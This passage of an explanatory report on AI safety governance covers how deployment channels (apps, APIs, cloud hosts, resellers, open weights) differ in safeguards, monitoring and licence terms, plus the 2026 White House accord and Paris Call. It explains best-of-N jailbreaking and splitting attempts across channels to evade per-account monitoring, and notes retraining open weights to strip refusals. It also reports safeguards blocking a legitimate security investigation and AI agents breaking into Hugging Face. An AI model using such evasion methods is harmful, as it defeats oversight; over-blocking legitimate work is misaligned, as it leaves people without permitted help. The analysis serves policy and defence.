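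When the January limits took effect on X, they did not apply in the separate app and website. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the app still let anyone generate pictures on 9 January. The BBC found that people without a subscription could also still edit images on the app and website, according to Capacity (2026). The second announcement, from X's safety team, referred to "the Grok account" and "Grok in X". It did not cover the standalone site, as Matthews (2026) noted, so it gave no date for extending the limits there. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics, told WIRED that "it works" when he uploads a picture of a person to Grok's image tool on the website and asks for a bikini.

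The first limit covered only part of X. It stopped free users from editing images through public replies to Grok, but they could still do so on X's desktop site or by pressing and holding a picture in X's app, according to TechSpot. Journalists at The Verge could still edit images in the prohibited way on 15 January. These failures suggest that the gap came partly from haste, since the company may have overlooked a second site just as it overlooked buttons on its own.

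Starting with public replies on X made some sense, because Grok posted its pictures there in front of the victim and everyone else in the conversation, and a subscription requirement gave the company the payment details of whoever had asked. But the harm did not depend on where someone made the image, since a user could create it on Grok.com and post it on X a minute later. The promise needed to limit what the model could do, but it only limited what users could do with it in one place. X and xAI had a common owner who could have ordered the same limit everywhere on the first day, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI had to negotiate over whose rules applied.

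### The partner's case for its own rules

A partner often knows more about its product than the model's developer does. Microsoft says that after the joint board's review, it separately reviews the model again inside the finished product, where it can add safeguards and measure their effect. In Bing, it added filters, instructions that steer the model's behaviour, and a cap on the number of exchanges in a conversation, because the chatbot tended to drift in long ones. OpenAI could not have tested all of these on the model alone. Partners can also be stricter than developers. When Microsoft offered Meta's Llama 2 on its platform, it turned on its own content filter by default.

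These reviews do not make up for the missing one in India, because a partner reviewing its own product also wants to launch it. Microsoft had a strong commercial motive, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that its employees worried ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing. The main benefit of the joint board was that someone with less to gain from Bing would look at the evidence.

OpenAI also had a conflict of interest. ChatGPT competed with Bing, so a veto would have let OpenAI delay a competitor's product and present the delay as caution. OpenAI described GPT-4 as the first deployment that qualified for the board's review, which implies that its own launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 had not needed Microsoft's approval. The difference is defensible because the first ChatGPT used a weaker model, but Microsoft's staff could easily have thought the arrangement one-sided. A partner has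 good reason to accept a veto only if it is limited to safety and someone other than a competitor settles disputes.

By March 2025, Microsoft and xAI had each published a safety framework (METR, 2025), so a partner's release of a powerful model is less likely to fall outside every written policy than it was in 2022. But if the developer classifies a model as dangerous enough to need extra safeguards and the partner does not, the partner can launch it without them and still comply fully with its own framework.

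Usage rules can conflict even more directly, because the partner has already made promises to its customers. Suppose a partner has guaranteed a military hospital a year of uninterrupted service, and the developer then bans all military use. The partner must either break its contract or ignore the ban. A partner can also end up enforcing a rule that the developer has dropped. This would have happened to Microsoft if it had copied OpenAI's military ban into its government contracts in 2023, because OpenAI removed the ban the following January without announcing the change.

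## Cloud platforms, API customers and resellers

A company can now offer another developer's model without a partnership as close as Microsoft's with OpenAI. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as available in Anthropic's apps, through its API, and on Amazon Bedrock, Google's cloud and Microsoft Foundry. The refusals trained into the model should be the same in all five places, but the model's instructions, the usage records and the people who read those records can differ.

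### From the app to the API

A developer writes the system prompt for its own app. This prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and it can include, for example, an instruction to send voters to an official website. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that its deployed models run with extra monitoring and "our system prompt" to reduce election-related abuse. It also keeps conversations from its consumer apps, so its safety staff can examine them.

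API requests don't include the system prompt from the developer's own app. The customer writes its own system prompt or uses none. The developer also has no direct contact with the customer's users, so it relies on the customer to check their ages.

The developer can still keep records of API use. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of all API use, including prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to enforce its usage policies. Customers can apply to have their content excluded, and approved customers become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI can cancel this exemption for a particular customer and model if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. It must first notify the customer in writing, which would also alert a customer who is acting dishonestly.

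### Voting questions

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. The test led to a dispute about whether the API lacks some of the app's safeguards. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of the answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline or go to the polls on the wrong day.

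Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. When a user asked about Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave deadlines for online and mail registration that were later than the real ones.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the testers had done part of the research through the API, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The testers said they had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and the web interface and found similar results. Their comparison was internal, so it is hard for others to judge, but it is direct evidence on whether using the API affected the results, while Anthropic raised only a possibility.

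If the testers are right, the app's safeguards did little to correct these answers. Anthropic's explanation would mean that its app gives better answers than the test suggests, but that voters who ask the same questions in another company's product may not get them.

In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both distinguished their chatbots from the models they offered through developer interfaces. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that when journalists tested models through those interfaces, Meta replied that the public would use its Meta AI assistant, which had sent people to state election authorities in most of its answers to the same prompts. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API version later.

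A developer could reasonably leave election instructions out of its API by default, because a company that uses a model to sort invoices does not need them and extra instructions might interfere with its product. A developer that promises to protect voters could still supply the instructions to its API customers and require them in any product that answers the public's questions about elections.

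### A teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o

Age rules can fail in the same way. In 2025 OpenAI's terms barred children under 13 from using ChatGPT, but a toy maker could buy API access and put an OpenAI model inside a teddy bear.

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the US consumer group PIRG, tested four toys with built-in chatbots. Companies market the toys to children aged 3 to 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Some would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth or suggest where a child could find matches or knives. One was Kumma, a bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics*.

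OpenAI confirmed to NPR (2025) that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. The suspension came a day after PIRG published its report, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear. By December the bear was on sale again, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, and PIRG found that it no longer explained how to light matches. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension, so it is unclear what FoloToy had to change.

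OpenAI could act quickly because FoloToy depended on its servers, but the timing suggests that PIRG's tests exposed the problem rather than OpenAI's own monitoring. OpenAI may have had little evidence of the problem, because a child's question reaches it as text from a business account. PIRG found that toy companies' guardrails made the toys more suitable for children than ordinary ChatGPT, but varied in how well they worked. If FoloToy had bought the model through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft would have had to find the company and suspend it.

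### The same models on three clouds

Who keeps the records on a cloud platform depends on both the developer and the host. The table lists the default terms for businesses in late 2026, before any exemptions.

| Channel | Claude Fable | OpenAI's main models |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Anthropic keeps all traffic for at least 30 days | OpenAI keeps logs of all traffic for up to 30 days |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag | AWS keeps only flagged traffic, for up to 30 days, for automated checks |
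| Google Cloud | Google keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review flagged prompts | The same |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic keeps all traffic for at least 30 days and may review what its systems flag | Microsoft may review a sample of traffic after it detects signs of abuse; OpenAI cannot see the prompts |

Anthropic applies its usage policy and Fable's real-time classifiers on every platform, so the table mostly describes what happens to a request after the model answers it.

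When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, customers on Amazon Bedrock had to agree to send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Amazon Web Services (AWS) now keeps the data and does any human review itself, and Anthropic receives none of it, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS can ask customers to explain suspicious activity and, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, can suspend those that break the rules or don't reply.

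The documents on Google's cloud are harder to reconcile. Google Cloud tells customers that they must share data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's automated tools examine the data there, and Google does say that both it and the model providers run such tools on the logs. Google also might not have updated its instruction since June, as it names only the models released that month.

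On Microsoft Foundry, customers pay for Fable through Microsoft, but Anthropic runs it on its own infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Microsoft itself hosts, filters and monitors OpenAI's models on the platform, and it can slow or suspend an abusive customer's access. It also lets every customer adjust how severe content must be before the filters block it. A developer would therefore need to know each customer's settings to tell how well its model was protected on Azure.

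A developer can still withdraw a model from a host. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, citing a US export control directive. Anthropic would find it harder to stop a single abusive customer on Bedrock, because AWS has the records that would show the abuse.

Hosts keep less data for many other models. AWS does not retain prompts to Claude Opus 4.8, and Google Cloud turns off prompt logging for partner and open models by default. Google Cloud advises customers to keep 30 days of Claude logs themselves to track misuse by their users, and Anthropic gives Foundry customers similar advice. This helps an honest company monitor its users but does nothing about misuse by the company itself.

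Google monitors the use of some rival models more closely than the use of one of its own. It logs every prompt to Claude Fable and OpenAI's main models, and its staff may review flagged prompts. Google also offers "Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive)", whose name suggests that it refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. Google may log prompts to this model, but the logs stay in the customer's environment, and customers with a Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from human review by default.

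### What monitoring misses without stored prompts

Some misuse is hard to recognise in a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works after *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

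A filter that checks each request and then deletes it cannot link the 300 attempts to one another. A monitor that keeps records could detect the near-identical requests and suspend the account after, say, 20 of them, when the attacker's chance of having succeeded would be only 18%.

An attacker can also divide the attempts among channels. With 15 attempts each through the API and the three clouds, no account reaches the limit of 20, but the attacker has made 60 attempts and has a 45% chance of success. To catch this, someone would have to combine the records, and AWS does not give Anthropic the prompts from Bedrock. The early June version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed AWS to share its classifiers' results with developers without sharing the prompts. The current version doesn't mention sharing these results.

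In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI accepts that there is a problem with its existing systems for customers with zero data retention, under which it keeps no prompts or answers. These systems evaluate each interaction separately. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse Anthropic has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. These thefts are difficult to detect without watching for unusual behaviour over time.

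Human review matters too. Microsoft warns that its detection of abuse "may be less accurate" for customers whose prompts its staff do not review.

### Why customers want the privacy anyway

Many businesses have strong reasons to keep prompts away from a model's developer. InfoQ reports that Bedrock's old guarantee that data stayed with AWS had helped customers get the service through legal and security reviews. When Fable 5 launched without that guarantee, one healthcare customer pointed out that it could not legally share patient data without a special contract, which it had with AWS but not with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, worried that US authorities could request European companies' data from Anthropic.

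The concern also applies on Foundry, where a large Dutch bank banned Anthropic's models over data handling, according to a practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026). Law firms and drug companies have similar difficulties, since strict rules govern who may read privileged legal material or drug safety reports. If these customers can't use a monitored service, they may choose an unmonitored one from a competitor.

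OpenAI and Anthropic have both designed compromises. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, previewed in August 2026, customers can keep prompts on their own infrastructure while automated systems look for patterns across them. OpenAI staff see only the category and severity of an alert, and can use these to decide whether to act against the account. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can also store the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's systems analyse recent traffic and send warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

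These designs should work well against a thief with a stolen password, because the customer also wants to catch the thief. They are weaker against a customer that is itself misusing the model. Under Anthropic's scheme, the warning might go to the people responsible for the misuse. OpenAI would receive a signal, but it would have to decide whether to suspend a paying customer without seeing what the customer had written.

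Anthropic's scheme is also arriving later than the exemption it is meant to replace, which lets eligible Bedrock customers use Fable with zero data retention until 31 December 2026. Anthropic argues that checking each interaction separately and discarding the data is "not sufficient" against sophisticated misuse, but it accepts this for these customers in the meantime. It has limited the risk by choosing the organisations and restricting them to internal business use.

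### What hosts and resellers take on

The Seoul commitments do not specify whether a host is responsible for another developer's model. Google's safety framework defines frontier models relative to Google's own, so it appears to cover only models Google makes. According to its documentation, Microsoft has evaluated the models that Azure sells directly, including OpenAI's, under its responsible AI standards. It has not evaluated the other models on Foundry, including Anthropic's, and tells customers to do their own risk and safety evaluations.

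A host has some reason to rely on the developer's tests, because the developer knows the model best and three clouds repeating the same biology tests would add little. But those tests may not cover the host's filters, the customer's settings or how the host handles warnings.

Much of a host's work on another company's model therefore depends on what the developer demands. AWS staff review prompts only when the developer requires human review as a condition of access. Anthropic did so for Fable, and Bedrock customers must now accept human review before using the model. This is good evidence that a developer with a model people want can impose safeguards on a very large host.

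OpenAI also keeps some control over exemptions on Google's cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, OpenAI must approve each request for zero retention there, even if it has already approved the customer for zero retention on its own API. Once OpenAI approves a project, Google stops the 30-day logging and no longer requires the customer to accept its safety addendum for advanced models.

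An exemption can also pass through a reseller. Anthropic allows certain products built on Claude to offer zero retention to their own eligible business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. The usage policy and the real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement. But the company using the model may be two contracts away from Anthropic, which has to either trust the reseller to judge eligibility or check for itself.

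### Why average coverage misleads

An average weighted by traffic can hide weak safeguards in a small deployment channel. Suppose a developer's app and API carry 90% of a model's traffic and block 99% of dangerous requests, while a reseller carries the other 10% and blocks only 20%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 20%, or 91.1%.

Now suppose 100 people each make one dangerous request. The number who succeed depends on how they choose a channel.

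| How the 100 misusers behave | Use the app or API | Use the reseller | Succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| They choose channels as ordinary users do | 90 | 10 | About 9 |
| Half of those on the app or API switch to the reseller | 45 | 55 | About 44 |
| All of them go to the reseller | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| All of them try the reseller, but it vets customers and admits only 5 | 95 | 5 | About 5 |

The average of 91.1% is correct only for the first row. If every misuser goes to the reseller, improving the app and API from 99% to 99.9% raises the average to 91.9% but stops no additional misusers. Improving the reseller from 20% to 90% would cut the number who succeed from 80 to 10.

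The average is more useful for accidental harm. The number of people misled about registration deadlines, for example, depends mostly on how many use each product, because voters don't seek out the chatbot with the worst information. A developer with limited time could sensibly start with its most popular channel when fixing voting errors and with its weakest channel when guarding against biological weapons.

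The last row gives the best argument for allowing weaker monitoring on some business accounts, because a misuser can't simply sign up for one. The argument assumes that the vetting works and that nobody steals an approved customer's key. With 20 stolen keys, 20 more misusers could reach the weakly monitored accounts, and about 21 of the 100 would succeed.

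## Published weights and modified copies

A cloud host can suspend a customer, and a developer can withdraw its model from a host, but neither can recall a copy that somebody has downloaded. When OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, it warned in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past their refusals, and that it would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

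People may be able to run a copy on their own computers, where nobody monitors for misuse as a cloud provider might. The smaller OpenAI model works on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, has about seven times as many parameters as the larger OpenAI model, yet it can run on two Apple desktop computers, according to The Standard's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

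Downloaded weights do not include the developer's filters or account monitoring, so honest companies have to build their own. OpenAI found that its open models were generally worse than its closed o4-mini at following a system prompt when a user tried to override it, so a company that relies on system prompts gets less protection with the open models.

That leaves the developer with two main tools, which are testing before release and the licence.

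### What a licence can require

A licence lets people use and copy the weights on certain conditions. Meta's licences for its Llama models set some of the most detailed conditions. Under the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to use the model for a list of prohibited purposes "or allow others to use" it for them. This works somewhat like a flow-down clause, because a company that builds a product on Llama has to consider what its own customers do. The Llama 3.2 licence also requires anyone who distributes the model to keep a licence notice in every copy.

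Meta requires large hosts of Muse Spark Open to sign a separate agreement before they offer the model through an API. The requirement applies to companies whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $20 million over the past year. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* attributes this to Meta's wish to stop cloud competitors from profiting freely from its research. Meta could also use the agreement to require hosts to run filters and keep records.

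OpenAI asks much less of gpt-oss users. Its *USAGE POLICY* for the models is two sentences long and requires only that users comply with applicable law. Its *Usage policies* (2025) for other products also prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. In April 2025, OpenAI decided to handle the risk of AI persuasion partly through limits of this kind. Four months later, it published the gpt-oss models under a policy that did not include them.

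### Copies that lose their terms

To enforce a licence, a developer must find out about a breach, identify the person responsible and take legal action. This is difficult when people alter a model and upload it under a new name. On Hugging Face, one user removed OpenAI's policy from a renamed copy of gpt-oss-20b in a change labelled *Delete USAGE_POLICY*, while another re-hosted copy kept the file. The deletion made little practical difference, because the law applies with or without the file. But someone could delete Meta's much longer list of prohibited uses just as easily, and the next person to download the model might never see it.

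Licences work best against companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. A large defence contractor will probably obey a ban on military use, while a criminal who downloads the model anonymously has little reason to follow the licence.

### Meta's exception for national security

On 4 November 2024, Meta made an exception to its Llama policy, which prohibited uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, Meta gave permission to more than a dozen US agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen Hamilton and Palantir.

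Meta could argue that the exception did little to reduce safety, since a hostile army could already download Llama and ignore the licence. The ban mainly restrained organisations that respect contracts. However, the exception depended on who the customer was, and the public had to guess which military uses Meta considered acceptable.

In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta now invites government agencies, their partners and researchers to email a detailed request for a further exception if Llama's terms forbid what they want to do. Not all of its newer models have the same restrictions. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model from August 2026, under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. That standard licence does not prohibit military use, so an army would not need an exception.

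### The drone-swarm trial

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $100 million contest to build software that lets a commander control a swarm of drones by voice. Bloomberg reported in February that OpenAI had not entered the contest itself, but that at least two of the successful entries included its technology (*OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said that two of its existing partners had chosen to use its open-source model, and that OpenAI would ensure any use was consistent with its usage policies if one of them was selected.

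It is unclear which policy the spokesperson meant. Bloomberg did not name the model. If it was gpt-oss, the policy that came with it required only lawful use. OpenAI's general policy was stricter, at least in late 2024, when it still prohibited developing or using weapons with the company's models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI signs deal with Palmer Luckey’s Anduril to develop military AI*.

Even a ban on weapons might not settle the matter. Shoker, who considers such policies deliberately vague, points out that the answer depends on whether turning speech into drone commands counts as helping to build a weapon. One could treat the model as a translator and judge it separately from the drones, or treat it as part of the weapon because the drones act on its output.

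The facts partly supported both readings. Two of Bloomberg's sources said the model would only translate commands and would have no role in targeting. The Pentagon's sample command, to move a group of unmanned boats five kilometres east, was fairly harmless. But a defence official said the interaction between humans and machines would directly affect the systems' "lethality", and later stages of the contest extended to "launch to termination". A graphic in one entry showed OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines, under the heading "Orchestrator".

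OpenAI had some influence over this trial because Applied Intuition, which led that entry, was a strategic partner and OpenAI might have helped with installation. OpenAI would have had much less influence over a contractor that only downloaded the model.

OpenAI applies its red line on autonomous weapons through its defence contracts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A contractor that downloads an open model may have no such contract. OpenAI's cloud-only restriction is also ineffective for open models, because anyone with the weights can run them on equipment in the field.

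### Who is responsible for a modified model

If a start-up retrains an open model and the new version causes harm, the original developer can reasonably say that it never saw that version. The European Union's AI Act places duties on a model's "provider". Under guidelines from July 2025, somebody who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm.

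The guidelines use computation as a rough measure. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission assumes a significant change if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

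Suppose a start-up retrains gpt-oss-120b on 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips for two weeks. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train the original. At the table's assumed rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, one chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour.

| | H100-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 2,100,000 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold, one third of the original | 700,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
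| The start-up's retraining | 33,600 | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Threshold if the original figure is unknown | about 23,000 | 3.3 × 10²² |

The start-up has used 1.6% of the original computation, so the guidelines do not presume that it is a provider. It would have to run all 100 chips for about 292 days to reach the threshold. If OpenAI had kept the amount of computation it used secret and the start-up could not estimate it, the lower threshold would have applied, and the same two weeks of work would have exceeded it. People who modify a model can therefore take on legal duties because its developer did not disclose this figure.

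These duties are fairly light if the original model does not have systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the new provider must document its changes, summarise the data it added and have a copyright policy for those changes. If the original model has systemic risk, the new provider must meet every duty for such models, including notifying the Commission.

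Computing power is a poor measure of danger because removing a model's refusals can take far less of it than teaching the model new skills. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the one-third threshold as only indicative, so a regulator could still decide that a modification using less computing power had significantly changed the risk. But Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission expected few current modifications to reach the threshold. Most modified copies will probably have no new provider under this rule, and the original developer's tests may no longer describe them accurately.

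### Testing for the worst case

A developer can partly prepare for modified copies by making a dangerous version of its own model before release. Ordinary safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, which reveals little about what it could do once somebody has removed the refusals.

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested what a skilled attacker with a large computing budget could do with the model. It trained private copies to comply with harmful requests, then tried to make them as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which was below the company's High threshold in both areas. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

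OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the retrained version of gpt-oss. On one set of questions about biological threats, OpenAI gave web access to its own models but not to the rival open models, which it also did not retrain to be more dangerous. The rivals would probably have scored higher with the same help, which strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss adds little. This comparison addresses only marginal risk, the risk added by one more release, and does not limit the total risk.

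Outside experts, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. The review was a useful check on the method, though OpenAI chose the reviewers and its own Safety Advisory Group judged the results.

Such tests become less reliable over time because people find better ways to retrain and use a model after its release. The developer cannot withdraw the model if it fails a later test, and would therefore need to leave a wide margin below its danger threshold.

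Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* concluded that the closed version of Muse Spark had probably reached the "high risk" category in chemistry and biology before the company added several layers of safeguards. Meta later said that the open version had received extra safety training and met the thresholds of Meta's internal risk framework (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). If the open version has similar knowledge of biology, the important evidence is how dangerous it becomes after someone tries to undo that training.

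One developer's caution also does not stop another from releasing a model. In September 2026, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if customers distrust open ones, but its motives do not change the risk. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.

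### The case for publishing weights

Developers worry about losing control of a model once they publish its weights, but customers often want a model that its developer does not control. Businesses that are not allowed to share their records with a model's developer can run an open model on their own machines. They can also keep using it if the developer raises its prices, changes its rules or loses permission to sell it.

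Open weights also reduce dependence on a few companies. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that preventing concentration of power was the clearest argument for them. Several hosts can offer the same open model, and their competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The institute still wants independent risk evaluations before each release.

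Security teams may need models that nobody else can restrict. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Vetted access might have solved the problem, but only if Hugging Face had obtained approval before the emergency.

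Researchers can also study an open model without the developer's permission. OpenAI avoided training gpt-oss to make its written reasoning look acceptable, partly so that outsiders could investigate whether such reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation argues in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that people can fix the flaws they can see. This argument is good for companies that want a safer model and will install the corrected version, but much weaker for misuse, because someone using an old copy to write malware has no reason to replace it.

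## How to draft a commitment that covers every channel

A developer that doesn't publish a model's weights can set terms that affiliates, partners, hosts and resellers must accept before they get the model, and a public commitment can require it to do so. The newest American joint pledge is a good text to practise on because it is one page long and leaves out most of the necessary terms.

### The White House accord of September 2026

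On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* names Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord has four layers of controls:

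1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
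4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

Because the first layer applies during training, it reaches models that the 2023 White House testing promises, which covered public releases, left out.

Connor Martin, who negotiated binding agreements with companies as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), objects to the accord's verbs in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, and Martin writes that any government lawyer would strike both words because they are unfalsifiable. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

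This criticism is a little too harsh. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the accord also contains the words "each of our companies are committed to doing this", so a signatory that ignored the four layers could hardly claim it had only expressed an opinion.

The accord's undefined nouns cause more trouble. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, noted that "alignment" and "robust internal controls" have no definition, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The accord does not define "frontier model" or "deployment" either, and its four layers do not mention affiliates or distributors. It is addressed to companies "training and deploying" frontier models, so a cloud host that deploys other companies' models but trains none could argue that the accord doesn't apply to it.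 The clause on hacking doesn't specify whose intentions matter. If a customer tells a model to break into a hospital's network, the customer intended the break-in, and the developer could argue that the clause covers only models that act on their own.

A term left undefined can stay that way for years. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises another framework for relying on "severe risk" without defining it. It compares this with a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years later.

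Two of the largest distributors are also missing from the list of signatories. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### A test from foreign-investment reviews

CFIUS reviews foreign investments for national security risks and can require companies to reduce those risks. By law, its agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin concludes that the accord leaves others to create all four conditions. Checking the text against these conditions for each deployment channel separately shows where it needs revision.

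An effective commitment reduces the risk if everyone obeys it. Under the accord, a company could arguably comply by running all four layers on its own API, even if a reseller offers the same model with no filters. Martin adds that companies will move money and computing power to safety only if failures hurt them more than falling behind does.

A commitment is verifiable only if someone can check whether the company kept it. The accord's external auditor could do this, but according to The National Law Review, the text sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and it does not require companies to publish the results. One auditor might examine every cloud host and another only the developer's app, and both could report that the controls work.

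Monitoring has to continue after the first check. The board committee helps because it keeps receiving reports. But the accord gives neither the committee nor the auditor access to a partner's records, and on some channels only the partner has records.

The accord has no penalties and no supervising agency. The Cato Institute, which likes the accord's flexibility, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish companies that break their public promises. That may be optimistic, since Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Clearer definitions would also make enforcement easier, because a regulator would need a promise precise enough to tell whether a company had broken it.

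### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by Emmanuel Macron. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. The developers promised to publish their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to create ways to shut them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared repository. This would make the Paris Call easier to verify than the accord, which lets companies keep their audits secret.

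The Paris Call promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no common risk limits, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The developer will presumably decide when testing is appropriate. A better commitment would require outside testing before every first deployment and list the exceptions. The signatories may still agree to this, since *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) commits them to establishing a common framework for evaluation.

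The promise about shutting models down cannot cover downloaded copies of open models, such as those of Mistral, one of the signatories.

The two pledges cover Claude unevenly. Anthropic sells it through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google signed only the accord, Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Amazon signed neither. Only Anthropic's own contracts could impose the same duties on all three.

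### Definitions that legislators have already written

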